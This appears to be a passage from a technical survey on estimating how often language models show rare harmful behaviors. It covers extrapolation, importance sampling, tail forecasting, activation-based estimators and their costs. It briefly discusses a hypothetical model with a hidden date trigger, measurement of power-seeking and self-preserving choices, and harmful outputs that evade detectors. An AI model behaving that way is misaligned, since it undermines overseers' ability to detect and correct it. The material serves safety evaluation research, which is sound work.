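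One method estimates how often a target model complies with a harmful request by mixing it with a related model. The mixture is the related model at $\alpha = 0$ and the target at $\alpha = 1$. The method measures the mixture's compliance rate at several values of $\alpha$. Below a rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ increases, so the method fits a line there and extends it to $\alpha = 1$. For example, if the rate is 0.3 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 0.03 at $\alpha = 0.6$, it falls tenfold for each step of 0.2, and the forecast for the target is 0.0003.

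A forecast like this is sensitive to small counts. With 100 rollouts per point, the rate of 0.03 comes from only three events. If there had been five, the forecast would have been 0.0014, almost five times higher. Fitting more points reduces this error, but the actual trend may still curve away from the fitted line.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using requests that the model never complied with in 100 rollouts. The task was to predict which would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000 rollouts. The method matched plain sampling's AUROC with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, but AUROC measures how well it ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates their rates. The method also beat importance sampling, but that baseline sampled directly from the related model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. Pernice and Aranguri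 note that their method needs a related model in which the behavior is more common, and that the straight line is an empirical trend that may fail elsewhere.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) measures the errors in estimated failure rates. Its main example is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare secret tokens safely in code. Two thousand rollouts usually contain no failure, and counting the rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand. A line fitted to four amplified points used 4,096 rollouts in total and came within a factor of about 2.5 of both counted rates. Reichherzer and colleagues attribute this accuracy partly to luck, because the line already failed at two points above the fitted range.

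ALE replaces the four points with one. If $P(\alpha)$ is the failure rate at a point on the path and $p_\alpha(x)$ is the probability of an answer there, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(x)\,\Big|\, x \text{ is a failure}\right]$$

The slope of the line is the average rate at which the sampled failures become more or less probable along the path, calculated from the two models' token probabilities. One batch of rollouts therefore gives both the height of the line and its slope. In the main example, the batch was 1,024 rollouts at one point on the path, and 124 of them were failures. A scan that uses no labels determines where on the path to sample the batch.

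In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of an independent count. The rates were as low as about 0.00001, and the estimates used at most about 1,000 labeled rollouts. That is accurate enough to tell a rate of 0.001 from one of 0.00001, but not to tell whether a new system prompt has cut a rate by a third.

The same batch can also supply an importance-sampling estimate, which reweights the samples. Reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation for short expressions, where failures take one form. For whole functions, failures take several forms, and amplification does not always reproduce them all. Reweighting was then sometimes far off, as in the two-form example above, while extrapolation avoided large errors. Comparing the two estimates requires no extra rollouts, and a large gap between them is a reason to sample more.

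### Sampling with a Markov chain

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, need neither a related model nor access to activations. They start from a graded score $\phi(x)$ and sample from a tilted distribution

$$p_\lambda(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-\lambda \phi(x)}$$

in which a negative $\lambda$ favors high scores. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so they use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each answer is a modification of the one before. At each step a program cuts the current answer at some point, the model rewrites the rest, and the program accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that leads to the tilted distribution in the long run. They then pool chains with different values of $\lambda$ and reweight the answers to recover the original probabilities.

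*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Chains and plain sampling each generated about 400 million tokens, and the chains reached probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. The conference's summary of the paper mentions using 8 million generations to study events that happen about once in a hundred trillion samples.

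Dorman and colleagues handle errors more carefully than most researchers in this area. They compute confidence intervals by resampling whole chains instead of single answers, because successive answers in a chain share text. They discard the start of each chain and drop any value of $\lambda$ at which the chains disagree too much. They also compare the results with those from chains half as long. Some estimates in the far tail differed by nearly 100% in this comparison, so the researchers trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

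The method works best with a score that rises gradually as outputs get closer to the behavior. A yes/no judge can't guide the chain until the chain reaches a positive answer, and Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother proxy in such cases. A probe's score might serve as one, though they did not try this.

### Rare outputs and rare contexts

All the estimates so far are for a fixed context that rarely leads to the behavior. They don't help when a behavior is rare because few contexts lead to it. If one input in 100,000 triggers the behavior every time, a test of 1,000 inputs will contain no such input 99% of the time, and sampling the answers from a different proposal distribution can't change which inputs are in the test.

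*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) searches for rare prompts in stages. Decoding is greedy, so only the prompt varies. The method starts with a batch of random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If three stages each keep the top 10%, and 40% of the last batch reaches the target severity, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.4 = 0.0004$. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. But their prompts are random strings of tokens, and they say the probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating how common the behavior is in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar idea to activations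 instead of prompts.

### Forecasting the worst context in deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the contexts in a small test to the much larger number in deployment. The method starts from each query's *elicitation probability*, or context rate. Even if no answer in the test shows the behavior, some queries are more likely to produce it than others, and the highest rates grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

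For each query with rate $r$ they compute a score $\psi = -\log(-\log r)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share $S(\psi)$ of queries above a high score follows

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a rate above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a rate above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line it shrinks by the same proportion for each further factor of ten:

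| Share of queries | Rate they exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have revealed the behavior. But the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include a query that triggers it in about 2% of sampled answers.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They compared them with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means ten times too high or too low:

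| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set rate | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one event | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest rate were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. For the error to average 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by more than three on average. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, rather than the overall rate of harmful answers. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest rate would exceed 0.5.

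In another experiment, closer to an operator's problem, they generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick the power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. Their forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. A forecast is most useful when no system prompt in the small test has produced a probability above 0.5, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

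Importance sampling can supply the context rates that such forecasts need. Angell and colleagues estimated rates for 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, then used 30% of the rewordings to predict how likely the rest were to include a rate above various thresholds. The predictions were reliable, but the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. They also used the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so their method can't forecast a rate higher than any in that distribution.

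*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the extrapolation fails. Random variation in the top few scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts of the highest rate were too low. Curvature in the tail can push the forecast either way. The dangerous error occurs when the test happens to lack a rare kind of input, so the line describes only the other kinds and the forecast is too low.

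Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In another experiment, an especially effective kind of prompt made up 0.32% of all prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of that kind, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 940 prompts.

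## Estimating rare behaviors from activations

Most methods that reduce the number of rollouts needed to estimate a rare behavior still need some rollouts that show the behavior, even if those come from an altered or related model. Using activations might remove that need. An ordinary probe is not enough, because when the behavior is very rare, the probe's false alarms far outnumber the real cases.

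### One real flag in 1,100

Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 context in 100,000. A probe flags 90% of the contexts where it occurs and 1% of the others, which would be an excellent result by most standards. Over 10 million contexts, the counts are:

| | Behavior occurs | Behavior does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,901 |

Only about 1 flag in 1,100 is real. As with judge errors, an analyst could correct the share of contexts flagged to account for false alarms, but measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough would take about 100 million contexts known to be free of the behavior.

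A probe's output probabilities can't be used directly to estimate how often a rare behavior occurs. If the behavior occurs in about 1 in 100,000 contexts, a random training set of 10,000 contexts has a 90% chance of containing no examples of it, so researchers have to train on examples they found or provoked in some other way. They then have to correct the probe's probabilities using the behavior's base rate, which is the number they are trying to estimate.

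The flags are still useful for deciding where to sample, since the behavior is about 90 times as common among flagged contexts as among all contexts. Estimating the rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 positive cases. Finding them takes about 10 million rollouts with plain sampling, but about 111,000 when sampling only from flagged contexts. The model must still prefill about 11 million contexts to produce that many flags.

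This estimate would be 0.000009, because it leaves out the tenth of cases that the probe did not flag. If the probe actually flags only half of the cases, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the error will not be visible in the flagged sample. Detecting it therefore requires some rollouts from unflagged contexts, where the behavior occurs about once in a million.

### Low-probability estimation

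Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a simplified problem in which researchers can check the answers. A program draws an input $x$ from a known distribution $D$, and the model outputs $M(x)$, the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[M(x) = t\right]$$

for a token $t$ that very rarely comes out on top. Decoding is greedy, so each context has a rate of 0 or 1 and all the chance comes from the input. The quantity is a configuration rate for a very simple behavior.

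The experiments used three small models with one, two and four layers and 512 numbers per activation. The eight input distributions included strings of hexadecimal digits, random English words, and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. In every distribution, the tokens are independent of one another. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs per model and distribution to get reference probabilities, and usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,536 times. With that many runs, plain sampling would miss even a token with a probability of $10^{-5}$ about half the time.

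### Quadratic logit decomposition

One of the methods, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), estimates the probability of an event missing from the sample by combining parts of different samples:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the last activation vector before the logits.
2. *Whiten* the activations, which means subtracting their mean and transforming them so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
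3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would give $t$ the highest logit, and take its direction. If activations followed a multidimensional bell curve, this would be the likeliest activation that produces $t$.
4. Split each whitened activation into a part $a_i$ along that direction and a remainder $b_i$.
5. Combine every $a_i$ with every $b_j$, and report the share of combinations for which $t$ has the highest logit.

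If $S$ is the set of whitened activations that produce $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \in S\}$$

With 65,536 inputs there are 4.3 billion combinations, but the program doesn't have to check each one. For any given remainder, the values of $a$ that produce $t$ form a single interval, so the program sorts the $a_i$ once and then looks up how many fall inside the interval for each remainder.

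As a toy case, suppose both parts are single numbers and the model outputs $t$ when their sum is at least 5. Four inputs give the pairs $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(0, -3)$. None of these pairs has a sum of at least 5, so plain sampling gives an estimate of zero. QLD combines each first part with each second part. Of the 16 combinations, only $3 + 3$ reaches 5, so QLD's estimate is $1/16$.

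That estimate is right only if the two parts are independent. Whitening guarantees that they are uncorrelated in the toy data, yet one part is zero whenever the other is not. If this pattern always holds, the true probability is zero and the estimate is too high. The estimate is too low if both parts tend to be extreme on the same inputs.

The number of inputs QLD saves depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. If both parts are normally distributed and contribute equally, QLD needs about $p^{-1/2}$ inputs to get a positive estimate of a probability $p$, compared with $1/p$ for plain sampling. At $p = 10^{-9}$, that is about 32,000 inputs instead of a billion. If one part contributes twice as much as the other, the number rises to about 100,000, and if one part alone decides the outcome, QLD needs as many inputs as plain sampling. The direction in step 3 therefore has to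 be unusually important, because $a$ covers only one dimension and $b$ covers the other 511.

In the recorded talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton explains that the team first tried to model the logits with a bell curve, which fitted the bulk of the distribution but not the tails. Splitting the activations in two turned out to be the useful part of the approach.

### How it compared with importance sampling

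Wu and Hilton compared QLD with two importance-sampling methods that look for inputs likely to produce $t$. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, and the other changes one token at a time in a Markov chain. The score was the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability $r$ and the estimate $\hat r$:

$$\frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1$$

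A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives averages over the eight input distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
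| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD at every size. QLD's advantage over a constant guess also shrank from 0.80 to 0.46 as the models grew, while the Markov chain's rose from 0.94 to 1.15. Three tiny models can't establish a trend, but this one is discouraging for using QLD on large models. Many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it never caught up. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limits QLD, rather than an uneven split, which more samples would have fixed.

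QLD was probably somewhat better than the table shows. Parulekar and Liu report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that fixing a bug in the public code for step 3 improved the results.

The scores also depend on true probabilities, which an operator wouldn't have for a rare behavior in a new model. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve, $a\hat r^{\,c} + b$, and chose its constants using the true probabilities of other tokens. The curve replaces zeros with a small positive number and corrects estimates that are consistently too high or too low. The table thus shows how good each method could be after recalibration against known answers.

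### Reaching the event in stages

Parulekar and Liu replace the recombination in QLD with adaptive multilevel splitting. This method works in stages, like Eshra and colleagues' search for rare prompts, but it operates on activations rather than prompts. They score each activation as the logit of $t$ minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model outputs $t$ when the score reaches 0.

Suppose a tenth of activations score above $-10$, a tenth of those score above $-8$, and so on through $-6$, $-4$, $-2$ and 0. The probability of reaching 0 is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. If each one-tenth share is estimated from 2,000 independent activations, or 12,000 in all, the final estimate has a standard error of about 16% of its value. Plain sampling would need about 37 million inputs for the same precision.

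The hard part is producing 2,000 activations above each level from the 200 that survive. The method copies the survivors and moves the copies at random so that they spread over the whole region above the level. To spread them in the right proportions, it needs a formula for how common any activation is. Parulekar and Liu use a fitted distribution, which they call the activation prior. It treats the whitened coordinates as independent and gives each one a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

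The full procedure for one token is:

1. Whiten 65,536 recorded activations, and start with 2,000 of them.
2. Set the next level so that about 40% of the current activations score above it, or at 0 if that is lower.
3. Record the share that survives, discard the rest, and copy survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy in 900 small random steps that favor activations common under the prior, and reject any step that falls below the level.
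5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

At 40% per stage, estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 15 stages. No stage requires a full run of the model, because the score depends only on the final computation from activation to logits.

The result is the event's probability under the prior, which may differ from its probability under real inputs. Parulekar and Liu checked this on 12 hard tokens with hexadecimal inputs. With a normal distribution as the prior, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with one for the Student-t distribution they chose and none for a prior with still heavier tails. The choice of prior made little difference on the two other input distributions they tried. An operator could not run this check on a behavior too rare to count in samples, so it would be hard to tell whether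 the prior's tails were heavy enough.

Repeating the estimate doesn't help either, because five runs for the same token gave nearly the same answer, while errors varied by orders of magnitude from one token to another. So agreement between runs isn't evidence that the estimate is right. The prior also keeps a version of QLD's independence assumption, and the random steps can reach activations that no text would produce.

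### A loss that can score zero

Parulekar and Liu wanted to score raw estimates without Wu and Hilton's fitted curve, but the usual losses handle estimates of zero badly. The Itakura–Saito loss and squared error on a logarithmic scale are both infinite for them, and ordinary squared error barely penalizes them. If the true probability is $10^{-7}$, an estimate of zero has a squared error of $10^{-14}$, while an estimate ten times too high has a squared error 81 times as large.

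Their alternative is the *shifted-power loss*:

$$B(r, \hat r) = \int_{r}^{\hat r} (t - r)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The integral adds up the distance between $t$ and the true probability $r$ as $t$ runs from $r$ to the estimate $\hat r$, with more weight on small probabilities. The small shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the weight finite at zero, so the loss treats an estimate of zero roughly like an estimate of $\varepsilon$. To compare tokens of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by $r^{\alpha-2}$, so that it depends almost entirely on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability.

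The exponent $\alpha$ sets the relative cost of guessing too low and too high. With no shift, $\alpha = 2$ gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. The weighted costs of a tenfold error are:

| $\alpha$ | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 |

Like the Brier score, the loss is proper for every value of $\alpha$. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting $\alpha$ to 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods and between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, where a false reassurance is much worse than a false alarm.

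### Why the best estimator depends on the cost of errors

The ranking of two imperfect methods can change with $\alpha$. For example, one method's estimates might always be ten times too high, while another's are exactly right for nine tokens in ten but 100 times too low for the tenth. The second method has a lower average loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ (1.62 against 2.96) but a much higher one at $\alpha = 2$ (9.44 against 1.40).

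The actual results follow the same pattern. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting is more often close to the truth, but some of its estimates are far too low. These are the average losses on Wu and Hilton's benchmark:

| Model | Splitting, $\alpha = 1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Splitting, $\alpha = 2$ | QLD, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
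| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

An operator deciding whether a model needs an extra safeguard would prefer QLD, since its errors are mostly cautious. Someone who wants the most accurate estimate might prefer splitting, which takes 300 to 400 times as much computing time per token.

Neither method is accurate in absolute terms. The best score in the table, 17.3 at $\alpha = 1.5$, is what a method would get if it were wrong by a factor of 110 on every token. A few very large errors could produce the same average, and such errors clearly matter in some cases. Hexadecimal strings alone account for about 90% of both methods' losses for the two-layer model at $\alpha = 2$.

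The importance-sampling methods did far worse here than under Wu and Hilton's scoring, with average losses of 225 to 707 at $\alpha = 1.5$. They often found no input that produced $t$, so they estimated its probability as zero. When the true probability is $10^{-7}$, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 334 with the $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu chose, and a larger $\varepsilon$ would reduce that loss. So the new ranking doesn't show that importance sampling is less accurate when it does find inputs that produce $t$.

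The reference probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its estimated probability has a standard error of almost 50%. Splitting's advantage over QLD is mostly on the rarest tokens. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently at $\alpha = 1.5$, particularly on the two-layer model.

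### From single tokens to whole behaviors

These methods have worked only for single tokens in models of one to four layers, with inputs made of independent random tokens. Operators care about whole behaviors, such as deception or help with a crime, in large chat models with real users. Wu and Hilton's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that a filter could easily block a single dangerous token. The importance sampling by Angell and colleagues is much closer to what operators need because it covers complete harmful answers from chat models, but it handles only one request at a time.

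The inputs are easier to fix than the event. QLD and splitting need only a sample of activations, which could come from real user messages. Whether the model outputs a given token can be calculated directly from the last activation, but no comparable formula determines whether the next 500 tokens will flatter the user. A probe could replace such a formula, but the method would then estimate how often the probe's score is high, which brings back the false-alarm problem for behaviors as rare as 1 in 100,000.

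Wu and Hilton point to the possibility of using a judge model to reduce a whole behavior to a single token, by having it end its verdict with "yes" or "no". One could run the judge on many rollouts, record its activations just before that token, and apply QLD to them. This might give an estimate above zero even if the judge never said "yes". Neither paper tests the idea, and it would still require complete rollouts. The estimate would also include any false "yes" verdicts, which could easily outnumber the real events.

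### ARC's reasons for continuing

ARC mainly argues that estimating the probability of bad inputs can be easy even when searching for them is hopeless. Its example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. No publicly known method can feasibly find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random gives a probability of $2^{-256}$ for that hash.

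Hilton describes a more worrying case, a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to write fake news from 2032 that is consistent enough to trigger the bad behavior. They could instead randomize details, such as the president's name, so that a few of the possible inputs would be convincing. If three neurons each respond to one detail, and the bad behavior starts when all three fire, a method that analyzes the network could estimate how likely that is, even if testers never find an input that causes it.

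ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a numerical example of this reasoning. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, then its probability is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$. The smaller number is enough only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product.

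Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate from activations might reduce risks for which nobody can find an example. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a model that deliberately causes harm would do so far more often than a harmless model would by accident, so even a rough estimate could tell the two apart.

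So far, the strongest results are for networks much simpler than language models. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied plain networks without attention, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their method calculates the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, without running any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its squared error was lower than sampling's over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. But these networks are untrained, so they lack the learned structure that makes a language model misbehave.

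### Objections to the approach

Several of the strongest objections come from ARC itself. A method that summarizes one layer at a time can lose information about how the network computed something. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes/no function of the input, and a later layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers match, which they always do. A layer-by-layer method may treat the answers as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match. ARC considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed and wants to model all the layers together.

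We also can't expect a general solution, because accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard. A fast method would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems. ARC argues that training found the network's weights in a limited amount of computing time, so a second process running alongside it might be able to record enough about why the weights work to make the estimate. ARC has not shown that this works in general, and it describes the settings it has partly solved as narrow.

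Someone at Hilton's talk questioned whether QLD really uses the model's internals, since it uses only the last layer. Hilton agreed that the distinction between methods that use internals and methods that don't is somewhat arbitrary, because the importance-sampling methods also use the model's gradients. He said that better methods would have to use the intermediate layers. QLD's results are therefore weak evidence for or against the broader program.

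The estimate also depends on a detector that recognizes catastrophic outputs. A capable model might produce harmful outputs that the detector can't recognize, which would make the estimate too low. ARC assumes that running the detector on every output in deployment would take too many resources. An operator with enough resources could block most of the detectable harm and would have less need for the estimate, except where blocking an output is itself dangerous.

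Even a perfect estimate applies only to the input distribution that the testers chose. Randomizing the president's name helps if the model's misbehavior depends on that name. But if the trigger is something the testers didn't think to vary, such as the solution to a particular cryptographic puzzle, the estimated probability could be close to zero even though the model will certainly misbehave once the solution appears.

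## What each method costs, and how to combine them

Sampling takes about the same amount of work for every new context, while a readout takes a lot of work before its first forecast and very little afterwards. Which method takes less work overall therefore depends on how many contexts an operator needs to assess. An operator can also combine the two by using the readout on many contexts and correcting it with rollouts from a few.

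### When a readout becomes cheaper

Let $c_p$ be the cost of one prefill and $c_r$ the cost of decoding and judging one rollout. Sampling $K$ rollouts from each of $m$ contexts costs $m(c_p + Kc_r)$, because all rollouts from a context can share its cache. A readout costs $F + mc_p$, where $F$ is the fixed cost of labels and training. The prefills cancel, so the readout is cheaper once

$$m > \frac{F}{K c_r}$$

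For a fair comparison, $K$ should be the break-even sample size, the number of rollouts that would be as accurate as the forecast. If rollouts for the training labels make up nearly all of $F$, the compute per rollout cancels too, and the threshold is the number of training rollouts divided by $K$. For example, if a probe learned from 3,000 contexts with four rollouts each, and each of its forecasts is as accurate as six rollouts, it takes less total compute than sampling after $12{,}000/6 = 2{,}000$ contexts.

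The threshold is much higher for the forecasters that He and Jiralerspong built. Collecting activations took them about 400 GPU-hours, and their training set alone contained two million answers, so each answer took at most 0.72 GPU-seconds. A forecast that replaces six rollouts would then save at most 4.3 GPU-seconds per context, and recovering the 400 hours would take at least 330,000 contexts. Counting the compute for judging would lower this number, since sampling requires a verdict on every rollout. If judging took as much compute as generating, the threshold would be about half as high.

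The cost of a prefill also affects how best to sample. Using each rollout on a fresh input is best when a new context costs nothing extra. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive the best number of rollouts per context when it does:

$$K^* \approx \max\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]}{\text{Var}(r)}}\right\}$$

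When context rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second fraction is 2. If a prefill costs four times as much as a rollout, $K^*$ is 2.8, and three rollouts per context give 22% less variance than one for the same money. But if the server has cached the system prompt, only the user's message needs a new prefill, so one rollout per context is usually still best.

### Costs that are easy to leave out

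Levy and colleagues say resampling takes dozens to hundreds of new runs per input, and treat it as a one-time step to produce training labels. That holds only if the configuration stays the same. Suppose that counting takes 1,000 rollouts per configuration, and recalibrating the readout takes 860. The readout then saves 140 rollouts per configuration, so the operator must use it on 86 configurations to make up for the 12,000 training rollouts.

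For uncommon behaviors, most of the labeling effort goes into finding positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positives. Adding many negatives worked better on average than using equal numbers of both. If a behavior occurs in 1% of rollouts, finding ten positives takes about 1,000 rollouts, and the other 990 are worth keeping as negatives. However, these probes were trained to detect misaligned behavior, and forecasting accurate probabilities may require more positives.

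Building a readout also requires access to the model's activations. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) needs them, and it applies one fixed policy to one model. The paper lists probes that users could direct with a written description as an open research problem. Such probes would lower $F$, because a new behavior would not require new training. Most API customers receive only a model's text, so they can't build a readout of that model. They can still forecast from the prompt's text or from an open model's activations, and the corrections described below work with any forecast.

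Some readouts need much more storage than others. At the two bytes per number that He and Jiralerspong used to store activations, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes. One vector for each of 500,000 contexts fits in about 4 gigabytes. Keeping a vector for every token would take about 4 terabytes per layer if each context were 1,000 tokens long.

### Correcting the forecast with a few rollouts

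To combine the two methods, an operator can:

1. Run the readout on a large pool of $N$ contexts drawn from the expected inputs.
2. Pick $n$ of them at random, and generate and judge one rollout from each.
3. Add the average error on those $n$ contexts to the average forecast over the pool.

If $f_i$ is the forecast for context $i$, $S$ is the random subset and $y_j$ is the verdict on the rollout from context $j$, the estimate is

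$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}(y_j - f_j)$$

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. It is closely related to an older technique called *control variates*. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the forecasts. When the subset comes from the pool, it becomes

$$\hat R_\lambda = \bar y_S - \lambda\left(\bar f_S - \bar f\right)$$

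where $\bar y_S$ and $\bar f_S$ are the average verdict and forecast in the subset, and $\bar f$ is the average forecast over the pool. If the subset happens to contain contexts with unusually high forecasts, its count is probably too high, and the second term lowers it. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives a plain count, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula.

The best weight is $\lambda^* = \text{Cov}(y,f)/\text{Var}(f)$, the slope of a regression of verdicts on forecasts. With that weight, the variance is

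$$\text{Var}(\hat R_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{R(1-R)}{n}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\rho^2\right]$$

Here $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between forecasts and single verdicts, which is the share of the variation in verdicts that the readout explains. For a large pool, the number of rollouts needed falls by the fraction $\rho^2$. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) derives this reduction for human labels, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives it as a rule of thumb.

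Suppose the behavior rate is 10% and the readout explains 40% of the variance. A plain count of 1,000 rollouts has a standard error of 0.0095. With a very large pool of contexts, the corrected forecast has a standard error of 0.0073, the same as a plain count of $1{,}000/(1-0.4) \approx 1{,}670$ rollouts. With a pool of 10,000 contexts, it is as precise as a plain count of about 1,560.

Explaining 40% of the variance in single verdicts is hard because no readout at prompt time can predict the randomness of decoding, which limits $\rho^2$ to at most $\text{Var}(r)/(R(1-R))$. If every context had a rate of 10%, even a perfect readout would explain none of this variance and save nothing. It would explain 40% if, for example, four fifths of the contexts had a rate of 0.5% and the rest had a rate of 48%.

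### When the corrected estimate is unbiased

A poor readout does not bias the estimate, provided that:

- the subset is a random sample of the pool
- neither the readout nor $\lambda$ was fitted to the subset's verdicts
- the rollouts come from the configuration whose rate the operator wants to know.

Zhou and colleagues fit $\lambda$ on the same labels, which is standard practice, and found the resulting bias negligible. The correction leaves the judge's errors in the estimate.

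A poor readout can still increase the variance. The probe that moved from a 30% rate to a 3% rate overestimated the new rate nearly sixfold. With $\lambda = 1$, the correction removes this error on average, but the exaggerated forecasts add so much noise that 1,000 rollouts are only as precise as about 570 without the probe. With the best weight for this probe, $\lambda = 0.28$, they are as precise as about 1,150. Even then, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 saves only 13% of the rollouts at this rate.

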